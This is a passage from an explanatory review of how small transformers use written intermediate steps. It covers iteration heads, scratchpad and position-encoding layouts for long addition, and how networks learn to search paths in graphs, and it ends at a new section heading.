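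If a network uses an iteration circuit, only an error in the last written state should affect the next one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting wrong states. A wrong state anywhere before the last one made almost no difference, while a wrong last state reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017. In a group, applying the same item to two different states always gives two different results, so a network that applies the rule correctly to a wrong state always gets a wrong result. Guessing among 60 states would give the same accuracy, so the result doesn't prove that the network applied the rule. But it does show that the network depended on the last written state and had no other way to recover the correct one.

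Networks trained on sequences with wrong last states learned to recover the right state, and reached an accuracy of 0.896. When the written state was wrong, the last layer read the right one from the upper layers at the previous position, where the network had originally computed it. Blocking that position in the last layer removed this ability, but had little effect in a network trained without errors. So whether a network uses the written token or the cached result can depend on whether its training data contained wrong states.

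Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on sequences that randomly left out some states. Probes at the last position could read the next three states, with later states appearing in later layers. When they suppressed the first of these states, the one after it disappeared too. The network was therefore applying F several times in successive layers. Networks that He and colleagues trained to write only every k-th result did not learn to do this. One possible reason is that random omission leaves many single steps in the data, so a network can learn F before it has to apply it several times in a row.

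The networks were trained on lists of up to 20 items and did badly on longer ones. They got the whole sequence right 99% of the time at length 20, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and 0% at 30. Zhang and colleagues had left out position vectors because doing so had helped with longer inputs in earlier work.

### What gradient descent is proven to learn

Cabannes and colleagues constructed a network that implements the circuit and found in experiments that training often produces it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent finds something similar in a one-layer transformer without position vectors. Their puzzles consist of clauses such as "b = +a" and "c = −b", each of which applies an action to one variable to get the next. The model writes the value of each variable in turn. By the end of training,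 attention concentrates on the last answer and the clause that contains the next action. The clauses name their variables, so the network can find the next clause by matching names. It therefore doesn't need the subtraction, which is probably why one layer is enough.

Huang and colleagues also proved that how far the learned solution extends to longer puzzles depends on the actions. If only one action leads from any given state to any other, as in addition modulo 6, a network trained on short puzzles also solves much longer ones. If many actions do, the network solves puzzles only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles of five objects move an object from place 2 to place 4. They say this ambiguity keeps attention from focusing sharply on the right clause, which matters more as the puzzle grows. If the right clause scores 5 points higher than every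 other clause, it gets 94% of the attention weight among ten other clauses but only about half among 150, because e⁵ is about 148.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They also prove that a remedy works. In each round, the network trains on its own solutions to puzzles twice as long as those it has mastered, so going from length 2 to length 1,024 takes nine rounds.

The theory seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result on longer lists. Their states are elements of the group, so only one item leads from any state to any other. This is the favourable case, yet their networks failed a few items past the training length. The difference is probably in how the networks find the next item. A variable name identifies it in Huang and colleagues' puzzles, but only its place in the order does in Zhang and colleagues' lists, and the networks had no position vectors to work out that place.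 If this explanation is right, length generalisation depends on the retrieval step at least as much as on F.

Other proofs simplify the retrieval step further. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Its one-layer network writes the results as a tree. For a subset of eight bits, it writes seven states by combining four pairs of bits, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Bits are represented as +1 and −1. Attention averages two of them, which gives +1 or −1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, and a fixed function turns this average into +1 or −1. If training supplies the correct intermediate states, the network learns the task in a single gradient update. Without them, no gradient-based method of limited precision can learn it in a polynomial number of steps, at least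 if the rounding errors are as unfavourable as possible. But the list length is fixed, so each state always depends on the same two positions, and the network never has to subtract anything.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) also shows that a transformer learns parity from exponentially fewer examples with written steps than without them. Its attention becomes sparse, concentrating on the few tokens that matter. The analysis assumes that each token depends on exactly one earlier token. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) goes further, giving the current state its own slot and leaving earlier states out of the prompt. As in the iteration circuit, a residual connection carries the state forward. But none of these proofs covers the full circuit, in which lists vary in length and the network has to subtract a marker's position.

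### Searching for iteration heads in large models

Language models write sentences rather than one token per state, so they are unlikely to contain an exact copy of the circuit. Cabannes and colleagues speculated that the early layers of a large model might condense each input sentence into something like xₜ, and the latest reasoning sentence into something like sₜ₋₁, before later layers combine them.

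The closest match so far comes from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which models counted short records scattered through a long text. Across 12 pairs of models or settings, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. The paper also examines attention in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the models listed the records, at the token just before each new list entry, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the text. When the models answered immediately, such heads spread their attention over many records.

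Like iteration heads, these heads fetch the next input, but they can't find it by position subtraction because the records are irregularly spaced. Interventions suggest that the models instead track their progress with an internal counter, which they update with each entry they write. On the same texts, a simple classifier could identify an entry's number from Qwen's activations at that entry in 98% of cases. When Qwen answered at once, the same kind of classifier identified the number of a record in the text in only 46% of cases. Key parts of the same mechanism also appeared when the models were told to list the records without numbers. The models keep this running state in the cached activations of the list, rather than in a written token as in the iteration circuit.

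Retrieval still fails sometimes, and Shan and colleagues point out that these failures accumulate over many records. If each record has a 2% chance of being missed, a list of 20 records is complete only about 67% of the time.

There is less evidence about how large models find the last result. Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier output, such as "Step 4" when it writes "Step 5". In the circuit of Cabannes and colleagues, by contrast, the layer 2 head attends to the input list, and the last state is the current token. Large models must need heads like those Pan and colleagues describe, because in ordinary prose the last result may be dozens of tokens back. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports such a case, in which models counting letters wrote intermediate counts and attended partly to them when giving the final answer. The evidence is attention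 shares in two selected trials, so it doesn't establish that the answer depended on the counts.

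## How does the layout of written steps help attention find the right one?

A good layout gives an attention head a cue that doesn't change with the length of the input. The head can find an earlier token only by what that token's key expresses: which token it is, which tokens come just before it, or its position in the text. Training rewards any query that finds the right token in the training examples, even one that would fail on longer inputs. For example, in "4324+0139=", with one token per digit, the last digit of the first number is six tokens before the equals sign. A network trained only on four-digit sums can learn to attend six tokens back, but in a five-digit sum the right digit is seven tokens back.

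### One sum in four layouts

Here are three ways to write 4324 + 139 = 4463, with a zero in front of 139 so that both numbers have four digits.

| Layout | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4324+0139=4463 |
| Reversed answer | 4324+0139=3644 |
| Index hints, reversed answer | a4b3c2d4+a0b1c3d9=d3c6b4a4 |

In the plain layout, the model has to write the leading digit of the sum first, and that digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 4324 + 5675 is 9999, but 4324 + 5676 is 10000. At the equals sign, the attention heads therefore need all eight digits, and the layers have to work out every carry before the model writes anything.

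If the answer is reversed, the model starts with the units digit, which depends only on the 4 and the 9. The tens digit depends on the 2, the 3 and the carry. The model can usually get the carry from the two units digits, which here add up to 13. If the previous column adds up to exactly 9, the model also needs the answer digit it has just written, which is 0 if a carry came in and 9 if not. So each new digit depends on at most five tokens, however long the numbers are.

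But those tokens are hard for attention heads to find by distance. To write digit k of the sum of two n-digit numbers, counting from the units, the heads have to look back n + 2k tokens for one digit and 2k − 1 for the other. Training on sums of up to 30 digits never requires looking back much more than 90 tokens, while a 100-digit sum requires about 300.

Index hints are labels written beside the digits, with the same label marking the same column in all three numbers. After "d3" the model writes "c", and a head at that position can search for tokens that follow an earlier "c". It finds the 2 and the 3 however long the numbers are. Heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve what came after it are called induction heads, and they are common in language models. The model also has to write the labels, but it can copy the "d" from the end of the second number and then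 go backwards through the alphabet.

A scratchpad writes out the whole of long addition. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced a format in which the sum looks like this:

| Line | Step just done |
|---|---|
| 4 3 2 4 + 0 1 3 9 , C: 0 | none |
| 4 3 2 + 0 1 3 , 3 C: 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 4 3 + 0 1 , 6 3 C: 0 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4 + 0 , 4 6 3 C: 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| , 4 4 6 3 C: 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
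| 0 4 4 6 3 | last carry copied to the front |

In these addition steps, C is the carry. The next two digits to add are always right before the plus sign and right before the comma, so a head can find them by their neighbours. The rest of each line is mostly a copy of the line above. A head can copy it by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and fetching the token that came next.

### How a transformer represents position

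Attention by itself ignores order, because the score between a query and a key depends only on those two vectors. A one-layer network without position information gives the same answer to 123+456 and 321+456. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Position Coupling* that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right. Deeper networks can recover some of the order, since each position attends to a different number of earlier tokens.

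Most transformers add position information. In absolute methods, the network learns a vector for each place in the text and adds it to the vector of the token there. If a place never occurred in training, its vector is still at its random starting value. Relative methods change the attention score according to the distance between two tokens. Rotary positions, which many leading open models use, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its place in the text. When the network multiplies a query by a key, the rotations affect the result only through the difference between the two angles, which depends only on the distance between the tokens.

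With relative or rotary positions, an attention head can learn a rule such as "look six tokens back" and apply it anywhere in the text. But in the reversed layout, the right distance depends on the length of the numbers, and training on short sums doesn't train the scores for long distances. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) say this lack of training is why rotary positions generalise poorly to longer texts.

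### Early scratchpad experiments

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of 1 to 8 digits. Models above a certain size solved sums of this length with a scratchpad, while models that answered directly failed even at 1 billion parameters. On sums of 9 and 10 digits, direct answers failed completely, and accuracy with the scratchpad rose steadily with model size.

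Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, 2023) trained networks of 10.6 million parameters from scratch on three-digit sums, so pretraining could not help. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was about 87% in the plain layout and 99.97% when the answer was reversed. A short scratchpad that recorded each digit and carry reached 100% with 2,000 examples, less than half as many as the reversed layout needed. A detailed scratchpad that also spelled out the remaining digits and the arithmetic at each step needed only 1,000.

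The detailed scratchpad needs fewer examples but more tokens. Judging by the size of the data sets, a detailed example has about 271 tokens and a plain one about 12. A thousand detailed examples contain about 271,000 tokens, while even 5,000 reversed sums would contain only about 70,000.

None of these networks could reliably add numbers longer than those in training. They even struggled with a length that Lee and colleagues had left out of the middle of the training range. The networks used absolute positions, so their attention heads had probably learned the digits' positions separately for each length.

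*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested two scratchpads that help separate the gain from finding digits from the gain from computing with them. Small networks learned to add four three-digit numbers, such as 811 + 856 + 239 + 313. The first scratchpad only grouped the digits by column, as 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3), and reduced training from about 60,000 iterations to 10,000. The second also included the subtotals 21, 10 and 19, and reduced training to 1,000 iterations.

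### Labels and RASP-L

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposed a way to predict which layouts generalise to longer inputs. It used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can either change each token separately or do a lookup like an attention head's. The language has no loops, because a network has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare the positions of two tokens or move one position forwards or backwards, but it can't do any other arithmetic with positions. This rules out the position subtraction that the iteration head relies on.

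The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only on short inputs. Its proposers don't claim that the network learns the program itself. Their experiments mostly agree with the conjecture. Networks trained to copy lists of up to 40 different symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly, a task for which an induction head is enough. When the lists used only two symbols, the current token no longer identified a single position, and the networks failed on longer lists. They also failed on plain addition, with accuracy no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training.

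Index hints made a large difference. Zhou and colleagues found that most networks that used hints and wrote the answer in reverse perfectly solved 50-digit sums whose carries run through the whole number, once the training sums had more than 40 digits. Networks that used hints but wrote the answer in the normal order did not benefit on these sums, because hints help an attention head find digits but don't shorten the chain of carries. These normal-order networks did generalise after training on data with many long carries.

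The same trick works for parity. For the input "a0b0c1d1e0", the network writes "+c−d+", where + means even and − means odd. It copies the label of each 1 and writes the new parity after it, so the last label shows how far through the list it is. Every network trained on lists of up to 40 bits solved lists of 50 bits.

These tests go only a little beyond the training length, and index hints look weaker in tests that go further. Cho and colleagues trained six-layer networks on sums of up to 30 digits, using their own version of the method. The networks did well up to about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 and above. McLeish and colleagues cite another experiment in which the result depended on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Some networks added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong. Hints also double the length of the text,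 which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training.

### Matching positions for matching digits

Cho and colleagues put the label into the position vector instead of the text. In their method, position coupling, the digits of a column share one position number:

| Token | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | + | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | = | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
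| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

At the equals sign, numbered 10, a head needs the digits numbered 9, and at the answer digit 3, numbered 9, it needs those numbered 8. The head always looks for the number one below the current token's, however long the sum is. To find the carry, a head attends to the three tokens that share the current token's number, here the 4, the 9 and the 3 just written. The numbering starts at a random value in training, so even short sums train the vectors for high numbers.

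Networks with one layer and four heads, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, got more than 95% of 200-digit sums exactly right. Cho and colleagues also constructed a network with one layer and two heads that adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of its vectors. That is more than eight million digits when d = 64. A trained network's attention patterns closely resembled those of the constructed one, with one head for the column sum and one for the carry.

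McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings follow the same idea. They number each digit by its distance from the start of its own number, and every number is written units digit first, so digits in the same column get the same position. Networks with 16 layers, trained on up to 20 digits, got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. Average accuracy on sums longer than those in training was 92.9% with a standard transformer and 99.1% with one that also reused the same layer repeatedly and received the input again at every repetition.

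These networks write no intermediate steps, but their results show that much of the difficulty lies in finding the digits. One-layer networks without shared position numbers had trouble even with the training sums. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on knowing in advance which tokens belong together. In ordinary prose, nobody can assign the shared numbers by hand.

Even with better cues, the number of layers still matters. Six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones, perhaps because they have the capacity to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. In multiplication by a two-digit number, a one-layer network failed even at the training lengths, while a two-layer network generalised.

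### Steps that depend only on the step before

*Show Your Work* and later studies found that scratchpads bring only modest gains on longer inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) offers an explanation based on a task's "globality degree", roughly the number of tokens a network has to consider together to learn anything about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch struggle when this number is high, even if a network that solves the task exists. Giving them a scratchpad without showing them what to write in it doesn't remove this difficulty. Training them on correct intermediate steps can, but they may then do badly on inputs unlike those in training.

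The paper therefore proposes an inductive scratchpad, in which each state depends only on the one before it. The step from state 40 to state 41 is then the same kind of step as from 1 to 2, so the network can apply what it learned on short chains to longer ones. Two special tokens control this behaviour, so a model could in principle learn it on one task and use it on another.

Turing programs apply a similar principle to whole lines of text. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, start from the fact that each step of a Turing machine changes very little on its tape. A network can imitate this by copying the previous line with a few edits. Their version of 4324 + 139 is:

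| Line | Step just done |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | none |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 4463 | answer copied out |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the network is adding, so "e" and "j" are 4 and 9. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far, and "^" means no digits are left. Except for the marks, the format is close to Nye and colleagues'.

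Hou and colleagues combined the format with a position encoding suited to copying. Their network has 12 layers and 150 million parameters. In each layer, six of the 16 heads can attend only to the most recent tokens, with windows ranging from one token to six. The other ten can attend to the whole text but receive no position information. The narrow heads can record which tokens came just before each position, and the wide heads can then search for the same run of tokens in the previous line. In 4324+139, for example, the token 4 alone is ambiguous because it is followed once by a 3 and once by a plus sign, but "24" occurs only once.

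After training on sums of up to 50 digits, the network got 98% of 100-digit sums right. It was about 97% accurate when multiplying by a one-digit or three-digit number over the same increase in length. The scratchpad for a 100-digit sum runs to about 16,000 characters, but the network kept only the last 500 tokens in view, so it worked from only the last few lines. This is possible because each line contains all the information used to write the next one.

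Copying by matching sequences of tokens fails when the sequences repeat. Hou and colleagues' proof that transformers can execute Turing programs assumes that no sequence of n tokens occurs twice, which is false for a number like 11111111. Their test on randomly generated Turing machines covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't show that errors stay rare over many steps. They also found that accuracy on much longer sums varied between training runs, and they describe the scratchpads as too long and cumbersome for practical use.

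### When written steps make a task harder

A scratchpad helps only if each of its steps is easier than the original task. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to name the most frequent symbol in a list, a task that a short RASP-L program can do directly. A scratchpad that required the networks to sort the symbols slowed training and made the final answers worse. A scratchpad without sorting had a similar effect.

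Lee and colleagues had the same problem with subtraction. A scratchpad that first decided which number was larger, and swapped them if necessary, did much worse than one that subtracted digit by digit and corrected the sign at the end. Most errors came from the initial comparison, which again requires the network to consider all of both numbers at once. The scratchpad helped little with sines and square roots, where the written steps contained powers or divisions about as hard as the original problem.

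Long formats may also need more training data. Nye and colleagues trained a model with 137 billion parameters to predict the output of short Python programs by writing out every line executed and the value of every variable. With 374 training problems, it solved 5% of the test problems, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

### Layout in pretrained models

A layout that works for a network trained from scratch may not work for a pretrained model, which has already learned to find things in ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reversed answers could lower the accuracy of models that had learned addition in the usual order. Tokenisation also matters, because a standard tokeniser may combine several digits into one token, leaving an attention head no separate digits to match. Both Lee's and Nye's groups therefore put spaces between the digits.

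There is less evidence about which cues large models use without such training. Symbolic-Aided prompting gives the model worked examples in a semi-formal notation. The prompt labels each rule of a logic puzzle, for instance "Rule8: Rough things are blue", and the model keeps a list of known facts. In a typical step, the model names the fact and the rule it uses, writes the conclusion "Gary is blue", and copies out the list with the new fact added. The labels work like index hints, and the list resembles the lines of a Turing program.

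*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 77% of the problems with this notation and 67% with an ordinary chain of thought on ProofWriter, a set of such puzzles. The two figures come from different studies, and the notation also shows the model how to proceed, so layout alone may not explain the difference.

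Nguyen and colleagues examined the last layer of Qwen3-8B on one ProofWriter puzzle to see how the model uses the notation, and they describe three kinds of attention head. Anchor heads attend mainly to their own position. Aggregation heads at many later positions attend to a newly written conclusion, such as "Gary is round". Copy heads link a phrase to its earlier occurrence token by token, for example when the model adds a conclusion to its list of facts. The copy heads look like the matching heads that Turing programs require, but they identified all three kinds from attention maps and didn't remove any heads to see whether the answer changed. Symbols such as the arrows received much less attention than words like "Gary" and "round".

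They then tried to strengthen the link between labels and rules. While the model read the prompt, and only then, they raised the attention scores in selected heads from each label to the text of its own rule and blocked attention from that label to other rules. A label comes before its rule, and a head can't attend to later tokens, so the change probably acted mainly on the worked examples, where the labels occur again after the rules.

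| Model | ProofWriter, before → after | Logical Deduction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7% → 82.5% | 88.0% → 89.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 65.0% → 67.5% | 51.3% → 54.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.3% → 76.3% | 91.7% → 92.3% |

Qwen3-32B's gains amount to 17 of the 600 test questions in ProofWriter and 5 of the 300 in Logical Deduction. On ProntoQA, another logic test, Phi-4 did slightly worse after the change. The layout itself mattered more. With a more compact version of the notation, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 88.0% to 74.7% on Logical Deduction and from 79.7% to 74.0% on ProofWriter, although it rose slightly on a fourth test, FOLIO.

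Labels may matter less when the model can keep its own count. In Shan and colleagues' counting experiments, Qwen3-8B still found the next record when it listed the records without numbers. Labels also don't show which rule to apply next. Nguyen and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rule or from incorrectly matching the question with the list of facts at the end.

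## How do small transformers find paths in a graph, and what do written steps change?

Choosing which rule to apply next often requires a search. Researchers study this in isolation by training small transformers to find paths in graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and here each edge has a direction. If the nodes stand for statements and the edges for rules such as "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", a path from one node to another is a proof of the second statement from the first.

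The network receives a list of edges in random order, a start and a goal, and has to write the path node by node. Take this tree, in which all edges point to the right:

```
A ─┬─ B ─── D ─── G
   └─ C ─┬─ E ─── H
         └─ F
```

The prompt might read "C→E, A→B, E→H, B→D, A→C, D→G, C→F", followed by the goal H and the start A. The correct answer is A, C, E, H. The edges A→B and A→C don't show which branch leads to H, so the network has to search the tree before it can write C. Searching backwards from H is easier, because every node in a tree has at most one parent.

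### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Its main method, backward chaining, starts at the goal and climbs one edge per layer. In the tree above, it would find the node after A like this:

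1. In layer 1, attention copies the first node of every edge to the position of the second, so the position of H in "E→H" now holds the whole edge. Attention also copies the goal, H, to the last position.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends in H and fetches E.
3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge that ends in E and fetches C.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge that ends in C and fetches A. The climb has reached the current node, so the network writes C.

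Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "deduction heads" for the attention heads that climb the tree. These work like induction heads, but they copy the token before the match instead of the one after it.

They tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal, swapping its output between two trees with the same node in that position should not affect performance. They made swaps of this kind for every head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Simple climbing can cover at most five edges because layer 1 only prepares the edges.

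For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. Suppose the tree continued from H through J, K and L to a goal M, seven edges from A. After layer 4, the last position would have climbed only from M to J, but another position may have climbed from J to C in the same layers. Since both stretches contain J, the last position can copy the whole second stretch and reach C. The network stores these extra stretches at commas and at tokens whose content the attention heads have already copied to other positions. Brinkmann and colleagues call the tokens used this way register tokens.

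A linear probe could decode the expected stretches from the register tokens after layer 4, with a score of 0.93 out of 1. To test whether the network used these stretches, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations after that layer with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

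The stretches don't fully determine the answer on long paths, because the network also has a fallback. In layers 5 and 6, the heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its first node and lowers that of its second. If the network has just written C, E gains from E→H, while H and G only lose. B and D each gain from one edge and lose from another, and F is unaffected. A would gain from two edges, but a separate effect lowers the score of every node already on the path. E ends up with the highest score, which is correct in this case, but the rule favours any child that isn't a dead end, whether or not it leads to the goal.

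The written path does little to help with this search. Each new node brings the network one edge closer to the goal, so later climbs are shorter, but the network must still make the longest climb in a single pass to choose the first node. The analysis covered only one small network and prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. Each node also had two different tokens, one for each end of an edge, so language models may solve the task differently.

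### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a faster method in networks of about the same size. Their graphs had up to 41 nodes, and a node could have several parents. The network had to output only the next node on a path to the goal.

In this method, each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from it. At every layer, attention at a node picks another node at the border of its set and merges that node's set into its own. On the long path from A to M, A's set might first contain only C, one edge away. C's set contains E, so one merge extends A's set to E. A second merge extends it to J, four edges away, and a third extends it to M. The reach can double with each layer, whereas a deduction head adds one edge per layer.

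To identify the method, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to find those that affected the output. They then replaced node names in the input to see which names each of these weights depended on. For almost all inputs, they found an unbroken chain of merges that covered the path from start to goal, but they found none in an untrained network. Many merges added less than the largest available set, probably because the networks had more layers than their graphs required. The networks may also use other methods on some inputs.

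The two studies may differ because Saparov and colleagues let every position attend to all others, including later ones. In a language model, the vector at a node can include only edges the prompt has already listed, which makes it harder to build complete sets at every node at once.

What the networks learned depended heavily on the training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on them did badly on longer searches, even at lengths that had occurred in training. Networks trained on an even mix of lengths were nearly perfect. But a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps and no longer ones.

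Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, giving each network 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Wider networks didn't reliably help. On 31-node graphs, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear link to how much training they needed to find the right one. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone probably won't produce robust search, although they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

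### The star graph

Without F, the example tree becomes two separate chains that start at A. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this a path-star graph. It reports that transformers can fail to learn to find paths in these graphs even when the test graphs have the same shape as the training graphs.

Language models usually learn by predicting each token of the correct answer from the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. For the answer A, C, E, H, the network learns to predict E after C and H after E. Each of these predictions takes a single lookup because C and E each have only one outgoing edge, but choosing C after A requires a search.

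The lookups are easy to learn, so the network soon gets these tokens right, and they stop contributing to its training. After that, it can learn the search only from the first node, which it gets right only if every step of the climb is correct. If each of l steps has c candidate operations, there are cˡ combinations, and one that is nearly right scores no better than a random one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

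They tested this on 200,000 graphs with randomly named nodes. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with 36 layers, wrote the whole path correctly:

| Star | Chance of guessing the arm | Path from start to goal | Path from goal to start | Start to goal, earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
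| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

In the usual order, the model did no better than guessing an arm. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks almost always followed its arm to the end, even if it didn't lead to the goal, except on the star with 20 arms. The failure therefore differs from the gradual build-up of small errors that critics of language models often describe. GPT-2 Large also stayed at chance when it had to learn only the first node, so learning the lookups makes that node neither harder nor easier to learn.

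Reversing the path solved the problem. In H, E, C, A, each node is the only parent of the node before it, so each step takes one lookup instead of a search.

For the last column, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes of the path with a meaningless token, which made the lookups impossible. GPT-2 Large then solved several stars almost perfectly, learning the nodes nearest the goal first, but failed completely on the others. Smaller networks trained from scratch succeeded only on the easiest star, if at all.

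### Why a tree can be easier to learn than a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the failure might extend to other tasks that require planning, such as writing a story with a plot twist, but they didn't test this. Yet Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to search trees by ordinary next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the star is hard because it contains only one decision, always at the same distance from the goal, so a network has no easier version to learn first. In the example tree, the network must also choose between E and F at C, with the goal directly below E. That choice takes one backward lookup, which a network can learn first and then extend to longer climbs.

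Frydenlund confirmed that standard training fails even on stars of nine nodes, then found several small changes that let ordinary transformers learn the task. One was to hide some of the path's tokens during training. If C is hidden, the network can find E only by climbing back from H, which is a shorter version of the climb it needs to find C. Another was to train the network to rank the remaining nodes of the path above all others. A third was to list each arm's edges in order, though still mixed with edges from other arms. That this helped suggests that part of the difficulty comes from attending only to earlier tokens. The methods that hide tokens were again less successful on larger stars.

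These results are strong evidence against a general failure of next-token prediction, but learning long searches can still take a lot of data. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which the amount of data needed to learn k steps without writing them grew exponentially with k. Starting with easy examples considerably reduced that amount. The number of layers matters less, since *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) showed that a number proportional to the logarithm of the arm's length is enough in theory.

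*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the training objective so that networks also learn to predict their own next internal vector. These networks succeeded on every star tested, while three other methods that look beyond the next token did not. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) studies models that don't have to write a path from left to right.

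### Graphs stored in the weights

A network can also learn a single graph during training, as a language model learns facts, so the prompt contains only the start and goal. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to predict whether a path joins two nodes of such a graph. Some networks answered directly and others generated a path first.

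Writing the path improved accuracy on new pairs of nodes. The gain was larger in graphs with longer distances between nodes, and when test paths were longer than training paths. A network that writes its path can join pieces of different training paths, one step at a time. The network first learned to write only edges that exist, and later learned to reach the goal.

To see how each step works, Khona and colleagues reduced the network to one attention head, which attended mainly to the goal and the last node written. They imitated it with a rule that adds the value vectors of these two nodes and picks the node whose vector has the largest inner product with the sum. The rule was right for 99.8% of 500 new pairs, compared with 99.6% for the network, and more than three quarters of their paths were identical. Nodes closer to the goal tended to have a larger inner product with the goal's vector.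 The vectors therefore work somewhat like a map, and writing a node updates the current position on it.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks that have memorized a star graph in their weights can choose the first node of a path correctly even without the rest of the path. They trained networks on the individual edges of one large star and on the first node of the path to 75% of its leaves. For the remaining leaves, the networks chose the correct first node with up to 100% accuracy, in stars of up to 50,000 nodes.

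This result would be surprising if the network stored edges in a lookup table. The score for going from node u to node v would then be Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ gives each node an arbitrary vector and the matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. Finding the first node of a ten-step arm from its leaf would take ten lookups in a row. But the network can also use the score Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), with the vectors arranged so that nodes on the same arm are similar. It then only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the goal's. In the trained networks, a leaf's vector was closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms.

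This arrangement appeared even when the networks trained only on single edges, and further training on first steps alone was then enough for high accuracy on new leaves. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why it forms, since a lookup table takes fewer training steps to learn and no more space. With this arrangement, a network can answer a ten-step question without carrying out ten steps in its layers. It can't do this for a new graph in the prompt, because training never arranged the vectors of that graph's nodes.

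### Writing the search before the path

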